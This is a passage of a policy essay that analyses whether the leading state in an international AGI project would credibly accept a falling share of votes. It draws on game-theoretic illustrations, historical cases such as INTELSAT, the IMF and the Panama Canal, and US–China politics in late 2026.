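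One aim of Forethought's project is to avoid locking in major decisions, and its draft treaty suggests a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any one country or person. The LessWrong post has a similar idea. If a superintelligent system refused to help its host overpower other countries, rivals would have less need to trust the host. But they would have to be sure that the system would refuse and that the host could not train this out of it, and no government has yet had to accept such assurances from a rival.

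A halt to the most dangerous work would leave more decisions open, because nobody could build superintelligence and use it to settle the future before the votes changed. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would begin in stages and include ways of locating existing AI chips and bringing them under monitoring. However, satellites can show the size of a data centre much more easily than what its computers are doing. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* warns that some problems in verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution. It also finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

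Early limits have a drawback for everyone, because a rule that requires broad support lets a few members delay urgent decisions, such as how to respond when a model proves dangerous. If the project postponed too many decisions, an outside competitor might make them instead. The members could allow emergency action as long as it expired within weeks, but they would have to trust the leader not to declare too many emergencies.

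### Influence that outlasts votes

A leading state can lose voting power and still get its way. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), a study of the IMF, the political scientist Randall Stone argues that international organisations work under two sets of rules. Formal rules govern ordinary business, while informal understandings let the leading state intervene when its important interests are at stake. In his account, borrowers that mattered to the United States could get loans on easier terms than the IMF would otherwise have set, without the United States having to use its blocking share in a formal vote.

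Stone also argued that weaker members knowingly accept this arrangement because the leading state has good alternatives to the organisation and will take part only if it can protect its main interests. The leading state can then agree to fewer votes than its real power would suggest, because it has other ways to influence the result. On this view, a schedule of falling votes might be easy to obtain because most of the leader's influence comes from outside the voting system.

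An AI project would give a leader many such informal channels. The leader's citizens might hold most of the technical posts, and its companies might run the training. Its security agencies could decide who saw the results, and other members would often have to rely on the leader's engineers to tell them what was possible. INTELSAT's members knew of this problem and set a separate end date for Comsat's role as manager.

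In the formula, *a*₂ must therefore measure the leader's influence rather than its votes. If the leader's votes fell to 40% but its engineers and data centres kept its influence at 0.6, the rival's gain would be 0.035 instead of 0.105.

The treaty can reduce the leader's informal control by scheduling changes in staff, contracts and access to information along with the changes in votes. It could require a second team, hired from other countries, that can train and test models without the leader's help. Partners would need to begin training this team years before the leader's votes fell, as Panama did with its canal workforce. Informal pressure on individual governments would be much harder to prevent, since a leader can secretly offer a small state money or protection in return for its vote.

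### Making the promise harder to break

If reductions are automatic, the leader's legislature cannot block them by doing nothing, as Congress has done with the IMF's quota increase. To stop them, the leader would have to break the treaty openly. This should raise *h* somewhat, but it would not stop a government that had decided to refuse.

Dispersed data centres go further because they change what the leader can do. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, since this can remove its rival's motive for attacking. European great powers sometimes did this when they gained territory, by letting the others make compensating gains. Similarly, a leader that put half of the project's chips on its partners' soil would have much less to gain by leaving. But the half at home might be enough for its purposes, especially if its private companies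 had many more chips.

The shut-off switches in Forethought's plan would let the partners disable data centres if the leader seized them. But the partners have a commitment problem too, because by the time the leader broke its promise, their hospitals, companies and armed forces might depend on the project's models. Using the switches would then hurt the partners as well. If the leader expected them not to use the switches, the threat would not deter it. The partners could make the threat more believable by keeping enough computing power of their own to run essential services.

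Dividing the key to the model weights would make it harder for the leader to take a finished model with it. But the project has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the building might then be able to copy them, so the hardware would need to hide the weights even from its operators. A leader with enough chips and experienced staff could also train a new model, so control of the old one would protect the partners for only a limited time.

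The partners could also use the supply chain. Forethought suggests they might threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI or stop their citizens from working on American projects. It proposes these threats mainly to persuade the United States to join, but the partners could repeat them when a reduction in its votes was due. For example, they could deliver chips in yearly instalments and stop if the leader kept votes it was supposed to lose.

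This leverage weakens as the leader stockpiles chips, because they keep working after delivery. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, would not be a founding member under Forethought's plan, so the founders could not promise to cut off its supply. The partners might hesitate to carry out another of Forethought's threats, to supply China instead, because doing so would help the project's main competitor.

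| Remedy | What it would improve | What experience there is |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reductions | The chance that the leader keeps its promise | INTELSAT's yearly recalculation and the Panama handover |
| Early limits on irreversible decisions | The share of the stakes still open | Supermajority rules are common, but untested for advanced AI |
| Dispersed data centres with shut-off switches | The chance of compliance, and the leader's later influence | Untested between governments |
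| Divided control of model weights | The chance of compliance | The mathematics is well established, but its use here is untested |
| Supply-chain leverage | The chance of compliance | States restrict chip exports, but have not used them to enforce a voting schedule |

The physical remedies would be the most effective against a leader determined to break its word, but they have no track record. Powell's work suggests that dividing a deal into small steps would also make it safer. He discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that also affects their military strength. In the model, the states never fight if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, but a concession that causes a large, sudden change can lead to war.

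An AI treaty could follow this pattern by pairing each small cut in the leader's votes with a small concession from the rival, such as opening one more data centre to inspection. Either side could then stop without having lost much. But the leader would lose its veto all at once, and it would have the strongest reason to stop cooperating at that point. The members could schedule the rival's largest concession for the same date, though each side would then want the other to go first, as in 1946.

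### Why allies might accept a weak promise

Most American allies would give up little by joining. They have no frontier AI programme to close, and they already depend on the United States for their defence. According to Forethought, their alternative could be an American project in which they have almost no say, so even a doubtful promise of more votes may be better than nothing. Forethought also expects a joint project that included the whole chip supply chain to be less exposed to threats from other countries, because the countries controlling its essential parts would be members. Members would keep some leverage over the leader that China would lack, so they could enforce the promise better than outsiders could.

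Britain's experience in the 1940s gives rivals a reason to doubt the promise. Britain had the first organised atomic bomb programme, but during the war it moved its expertise into the American Manhattan Project and became the junior partner. In July 1946, less than a year after the project succeeded, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended the collaboration. Goldschmidt recounts that the British government secretly decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb.

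The United States cut off Britain, a close ally, while American diplomats were offering to share atomic technology with the world. Britain had enough scientists to start again, but an ally that closed its AI laboratories and sent its researchers to an American project might not. Allies would be safer if they received models, trained staff and working data centres throughout the interim period, because they would still have these if the promise were broken.

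### China

China has more to lose by joining. Its best models are months behind the American ones, and under Forethought's plan it would have to stop large training runs that the project had not approved. Suppose China's independent programme was worth 0.05 on the scale used above as insurance against a broken promise. A promise worth 0.105 would make up for losing it, but one worth 0.015 would not. An ally with no programme to give up might accept either promise.

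China would also have less reason to expect fair treatment. Forethought wants a coalition of democratic countries to govern the project and is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. China would be invited to buy equity, but even buying all the equity on sale would not give it a veto. Countries that stayed outside the project and kept training large models would lose all AI-related trade. Beijing could describe the arrangement as a way to preserve an American monopoly, much as Molotov described the Baruch Plan.

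Forethought recognises that frightened outsiders might steal model weights, neglect safety or even attack data centres. It therefore proposes that the project offer countries in good standing a share of the profits and of newly valuable resources, and commit not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Like the promise about votes, these commitments would bind the project least when it was powerful enough to ignore them. Benefits that China could receive immediately, such as access to models, would be more convincing than a share of resources that nobody controls yet.

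China's public position is that all countries should take part in governing AI as equals. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. An action plan China published at the same time supported the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance. In September 2025 President Xi Jinping launched a broader Global Governance Initiative. Its first principle, sovereign equality, is that all countries should participate, make decisions and benefit as equals, whatever their size or wealth. Xi promoted the AI organisation again at a summit of Pacific economies in South Korea that November.

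Even a temporary American majority would be hard to reconcile with these statements. But equal participation does not have to mean equal votes, and China accepts weighted voting elsewhere. At the IMF, its central bank governor has asked for a new quota formula and firm deadlines rather than one vote per country. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded, it has about 26% of the votes, and the most important decisions need 75%, so China can veto them. China may object less to unequal votes than to the United States having more of them.

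Beijing might therefore consider a schedule that gave it a blocking share early and brought the American share down to the same level by a fixed date. It would probably want at least the first reduction before it opened its data centres or stopped any training, while Washington would want inspections before it gave up any votes. Gromyko and Baruch had the same disagreement in 1946 over whether the United States should give up its bombs before inspections began, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

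## Would the leading state agree to it?

The leading state must be willing to promise to reduce its votes before others can decide whether to believe the promise. The United States can build advanced AI without an international vote, and it has a mixed record on giving up voting power. It gave up its majority in INTELSAT but has kept its veto at the IMF for eighty years.

### What the leader could gain

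In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry explained why a dominant state might choose to limit its own power. He compared how the winners of major wars organised the peace in 1815, 1919 and 1945. A winner can force its will on others for a while, but doing so uses up its resources, and weaker states resist or wait for it to decline. If it joins institutions that restrain it, those states have less to fear and more reason to cooperate. The winner gives up some of what it could take immediately, and in return gets rules that suit it and may outlast its power. This exchange is most attractive to a state that expects its power to decline.

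A promise to give up votes later could be part of such a bargain, but a leading state would offer it only if other states refused to join without it. A declining state would rather keep its votes, because they become more valuable as its other sources of power shrink.

In INTELSAT, the United States agreed to share control even though it could have built a satellite network alone. According to Forethought, Comsat raised $200 million from investors, who wanted more shares than it had to sell, and ordered its first satellite before the other countries had signed anything. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they couldn't.

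The US government's reasons were mainly political. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first person into space, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success in a field where the United States was ahead. His government also wanted to reach developing countries with a satellite service before they turned to communism. Without a public programme, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a network of lower, moving satellites that needed expensive ground stations. That network would have served mainly rich countries, since most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe.

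The most important choice for Washington was therefore the type of satellite, and it came early. The American negotiators also expected their technical lead to shrink whatever they signed, so they gave up later votes they might have struggled to keep anyway. A leading AI state might make the same trade if it cared most about a few early choices, such as which company builds AGI and what goals the system has. But it would also need to believe, as the negotiators did in 1964, that its position would weaken with time.

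Forethought lists several benefits of a joint AI project that the United States could not easily get alone, including help with the cost. States in good standing would receive their 10% of the equity without paying, so the United States would pay 58% (52/90) of the cost and receive 52% of the profits. On a $1 trillion training run, the other investors would contribute about $420 billion.

However, Forethought also wants the project's training runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. If a run three times larger cost $3 trillion, the American share would be $1.7 trillion, more than the whole cost of the smaller run. The main benefit would therefore be a more powerful system, not savings. Private investors also pay for most American AI today, so a joint project could require new government spending.

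The project might also attract better staff. Foreign researchers could be reluctant to help the United States dominate their own countries, and some of the best American researchers might refuse to work on a purely national government project. Forethought thinks both groups would be more willing to join an international project and put up with its strict security.

The partners could also give American buyers priority for advanced chips, or promise to supply the best chips only to the project. With guaranteed demand, the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC might expand faster. But the United States has already persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China without giving them votes on American AI, and it may expect to get more such help on the same terms.

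Foreign partners could also make it harder for any one person to misuse AGI. American citizens might value this protection more than the president would, because it would limit the president's power.

Allies could also try to deter the United States from refusing. They could withhold chips, close their markets, or build a rival programme, which Forethought calls an "Airbus for AGI" after the European aircraft maker. Some countries could threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Forethought concedes that many of these threats seem unlikely today. It argues that they might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little under its plan and would still control most decisions.

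A schedule of falling votes is a much larger concession, so the threats would have to be more credible to win it. Forethought expects governments to take extreme measures only if they believe that superintelligence is close, so the threats would be most credible then. But that is also when an American president would be least willing to give up control.

If American leaders instead thought AI would be about as important as electricity, they would care more about sharing costs and less about keeping control forever. They might then find it fairly easy to promise to accept fewer votes in ten years. Forethought considers this outlook more likely than belief in an intelligence explosion, but thinks it makes an international project less likely.

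### What it could lose

A leader that expects its advantage to grow has little reason to schedule a reduction in its own votes. The best argument for agreeing is that its forecast could be wrong. For example, a treaty could guarantee the United States 25% of the votes however far it fell behind. That share could not block a decision by itself under a two-thirds rule, but a country that had lost its lead might struggle to negotiate for as much. The guarantee would insure against falling behind, so a government that is sure of staying ahead would see little point in it.

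Military value is harder to deal with. INTELSAT's members could keep separate satellites for their armed forces, but members of Forethought's proposed project would have to ban frontier training runs outside it, so the US armed forces would depend on models that other governments had helped to choose. According to Forethought, American arms-export rules also restricted what INTELSAT could learn from military satellite programmes. Similar rules could stop a joint AI project from sharing its results with its own members.

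Forethought suggests giving full technical access only to a small group, such as the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence. It adds that AI might one day make it possible to check that nobody is using a shared model for military purposes, though this is far from certain. The treaty could instead exempt military work, but the leader could then do much of its frontier research under the exemption. Its votes in the project would still fall on schedule, but the project would no longer include the most important work.

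A joint project could also be slow, and Forethought worries that bureaucracy might let competitors overtake it. Forethought relies on the American majority to address this. More governments would also have access to the project's secrets, giving spies more targets.

That answer stops working soon after the votes begin to fall. Once the American share dropped to 50% or below, the United States would need at least one ally for every ordinary decision. Members could avoid much of the delay by leaving daily business to a professional manager, as INTELSAT did with Comsat, and voting only on budgets and important choices. But the United States could no longer overrule that manager on its own.

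American leaders would also ask who received the votes they gave up. Suppose China bought all the equity on sale in Forethought's plan, so that it had 23% of the votes, and the 10% for states in good standing carried votes too. If the American share then fell from 52% to 32%, and the other members divided the 20 points in proportion to their existing votes, China would have about 33% of the votes, slightly more than the United States.

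| Holder | Before | If everyone else shares the 20 points | If only the eight other founders share them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 32.0% | 32% |
| The eight other founders | 15% | 21.3% | 35% |
| China | 23% | 32.6% | 23% |
| States in good standing | 10% | 14.2% | 10% |

Under the proportional rule, China would have more votes than the United States and almost enough to block major decisions. An American president would probably not accept that. If the votes went only to the other founders, China would gain nothing directly, though the United States would still lose its veto. The rule for redistributing votes therefore matters to the leading state as much as the size of the reduction. A version that reassured the United States would also be much less attractive to China.

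### A permanent right to stop

A government might also fear losing control over safety. Its partners could outvote it and release a model its own experts considered dangerous. They could also block the release of a system it wanted quickly, perhaps to defend its computer networks against an attack.

The treaty could address the fear of a dangerous release by giving the leader a permanent veto over certain steps, even as the leader lost the power to force its own proposals through. The veto might cover training runs above a certain size, the release of model weights and putting an AI system in control of weapons. On everything else, the leader's votes would fall on schedule.

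This would leave the leading state with considerable power over the listed steps. If it has 30% of the votes and three partners split the rest equally, a two-thirds rule gives all four a Banzhaf index of 25% on ordinary matters. If a listed step also needs the leader's consent, it passes only if the leader and at least two partners vote for it. For those decisions, the leader's index is 40% and each partner's is 20%, the same as if the leader still held 40% of the votes.

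The leader could misuse such a right. It might call every foreign model unsafe, or block a useful training run until its partners gave way on profits. The members could limit this in several ways:

- The right would apply only to steps on the list, and never to proposals for stricter safety limits.
- An objection would expire after six months unless another member or a technical panel supported it.
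- Any two other members acting together could stop the same steps.

Under these rules the leader could still block a dangerous release long enough for others to examine it. It could not use the right to protect its own companies from regulation, which a general veto would allow.

The American government could already shut down the half of the project's data centres on its soil, but it could not stop six other founders from unlocking a model and running it elsewhere. A written right would at least make unlocking the model in this way a clear breach of the treaty.

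A right to block action does not help a leader that wants to act quickly, and giving other members the same right would make its position worse. While China remained outside the project, Washington might see every delay as dangerous. The arrangement suits a leader that mainly fears an accident much better than one that mainly fears losing a race.

### When both sides could come out ahead

The formula for a rival's gain from a promised reduction also gives the leader's loss. If influence is the only thing at stake, whatever the rival gains must come from the leader. Take again a leader with an even chance of keeping its promise to cut its influence from 0.7 to 0.4, after the members have settled 30% of the stakes. The rival gains 0.105, so the leader loses 0.105. (The numbers are again only an illustration.)

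The rival could offer to close its independent AI programme in exchange for the reduction. If closing it moves 0.05 of influence from the rival to the leader, the leader is still 0.055 worse off and refuses. If the members settle 90% of the stakes early, the reduction moves only 0.015 from the leader to the rival. The leader then gains 0.035, but the rival loses 0.035 and refuses. As long as the two sides agree on the numbers and want only influence, no trade can make both better off.

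Both states could gain from a deal if they disagree about how early the stakes will be settled. Suppose the leader believes that an intelligence explosion is coming and that 90% of the stakes will be settled early. Its rival expects slower progress and puts the figure at 30%. The leader then expects to lose 0.015 by giving up later votes, while the rival expects to gain 0.105. If the rival closes its programme in exchange, the leader expects to be 0.035 better off overall and the rival 0.055.

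If the two states accept the deal because they disagree about how much later votes will be worth, at least one of them must be wrong, and the deal could collapse when that state finds out. The rival also has reason to be suspicious, because the leader's laboratories know more than anyone else about how fast their systems are improving. The offer may therefore be a sign that later votes will be worth little. A rival that drew this conclusion would lower its estimate of their value and might turn the offer down.

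The two sides could also agree on the facts but care about different decisions, as the United States and Europe did to some extent in INTELSAT. For example, the alternative might be an institution in which the leader's influence stays at 0.6, while the new proposal gives it 0.7 at first and 0.4 later. The leader puts 80% of the weight on early decisions, such as the system's goals and security. Its partners put only 40% on them because they care more about long-term access and profits.

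The change is worth 0.04 to the leader (0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.2) and 0.08 to its partners (0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.1). Both gain without either having to be mistaken, which makes this kind of deal more stable than one that depends on the two sides having different forecasts.

This calculation assumes that the leader will certainly keep its promise. If it might instead stay at 0.7, its partners gain only if the chance that it complies is above about 56%. The leader gains either way, and gains more if it breaks its promise. It would probably be eager to sign whether or not it meant to comply, so its eagerness is not evidence that it will.

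Finally, an agreement could create something of value for everyone, such as a lower risk of disaster. Suppose that a race carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything at stake, and that an institution would cut the risk to 5%. In the race, the leader expects 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, and the rival 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. With the institution and the reduction in votes from the first example, the leader's average influence is 0.595 and the rival's is 0.405. Multiplying by 0.95 to account for the remaining risk gives 0.565 and 0.385.

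| Situation | Leader's gain | Rival's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both expect 30% of the stakes to be settled early | −0.055 | 0.055 |
| Both expect 90% to be settled early | 0.035 | −0.035 |
| Leader expects 90%, rival expects 30% | 0.035 | 0.055 |
| Different priorities, with a reliable promise | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| A lower risk of disaster | 0.005 | 0.145 |

The leader only just benefits from the safer arrangement. If the institution cut the risk to 10% rather than 5%, the leader would be better off racing. The leader would do best with an institution in which its votes never fell. By this calculation the rival would accept that too, since its expected payoff would be 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, more than it could expect from the race. A shared danger therefore makes an agreement possible but does not settle its terms. To get the leader to accept a reduction in its votes, the rival has to convince the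 leader that it would reject a worse offer, even if that left the rival worse off.

An institution made up only of American allies would not end a race with China, though it might give the United States more time. Forethought hopes that if members pooled their resources, the project would be far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments, and says that even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable. That benefit depends on the United States being willing to slow down.

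### American politics at the end of 2026

President Trump does not appear to see much value in slowing down. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he worried about giving up the American edge over China and thought winning would itself help deal with the risks. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported that he said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", and Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reported that he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax".

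A president who doesn't believe in the danger will not give up votes to reduce it. In the example above, if neither a race nor an institution carried any risk of disaster, a leading state that accepted the reduction would lose 0.105.

Trump's tone softened after his party lost both houses of Congress in November's midterm elections, a defeat that CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) called an "extraordinary midterm repudiation". *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that he told the programme "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them. But he rejected any rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he claimed has no guardrails. (China has in fact regulated public generative AI services since 2023, largely to control what they produce.)

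The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures at home. In late September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. As the Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord is between the companies and their own government, with no role for other countries.

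Trump has also been withdrawing the United States from international bodies. A memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), ordered departments to withdraw the country from 35 organisations outside the United Nations and 31 within it. They include the main UN climate treaty and the scientific panel that advises governments on climate change. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) said that these bodies work against American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) quoted the White House's complaint that many of them promote "global governance".

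The list does not include the IMF, the World Bank or the United Nations itself, in all of which the United States has some kind of veto. Special voting power cannot be the administration's only reason for staying in a body, because the list also leaves out some in which the United States has only one vote, such as the International Telecommunication Union.

The climate treaty shows that the United States can leave an agreement much more easily than it can join one. The Senate approved the treaty in 1992, but the president ordered the withdrawal with a memorandum. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty but does not specify who may end one. A 2023 law bars the president from leaving NATO without the approval of the Senate or a new act of Congress. A similar law for an AI institution would make the American promise more credible, though a later Congress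 could repeal it.

If all 100 senators voted, 34 could defeat an AI treaty. Even after their victory in November, the Democrats would almost certainly need Republican support to approve one. The Senate has rejected limits before on a technology in which the United States was strong. In 1999 it voted 51 to 48 against the treaty banning nuclear tests.

A president could avoid the two-thirds requirement by asking both houses of Congress to approve membership through an ordinary law, as they did for the IMF in 1945. Congress would have to act in any case if the project needed public money or a ban on private training runs. It has yet to approve an increase in IMF quotas that has been pending since 2023, even though the increase would not take any votes from the United States. The president could also sign an executive agreement without Congress, but a successor could cancel it, so it would be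 a weak basis for reductions in the 2030s.

The timing has one political advantage. The president who signed the treaty would enjoy the extra votes, and a successor would have to give them up. President Carter similarly left the Panama Canal handover to a later president. Opponents could still campaign against the treaty immediately, as Ronald Reagan did against Carter's.

The dialogue with China is the clearest sign that Washington sees some shared interest in reducing the risks of AI, but the two governments use different names for the technology. The Chinese government's version of the announcement refers to AI throughout, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both versions describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions joint decisions.

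On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

Nine days later Trump and Xi met amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips. George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said progress was much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December. If their officials begin comparing testing methods, they could produce some of the shared measurements that a voting formula would need. But neither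 government has offered the other a vote on what its companies may build.
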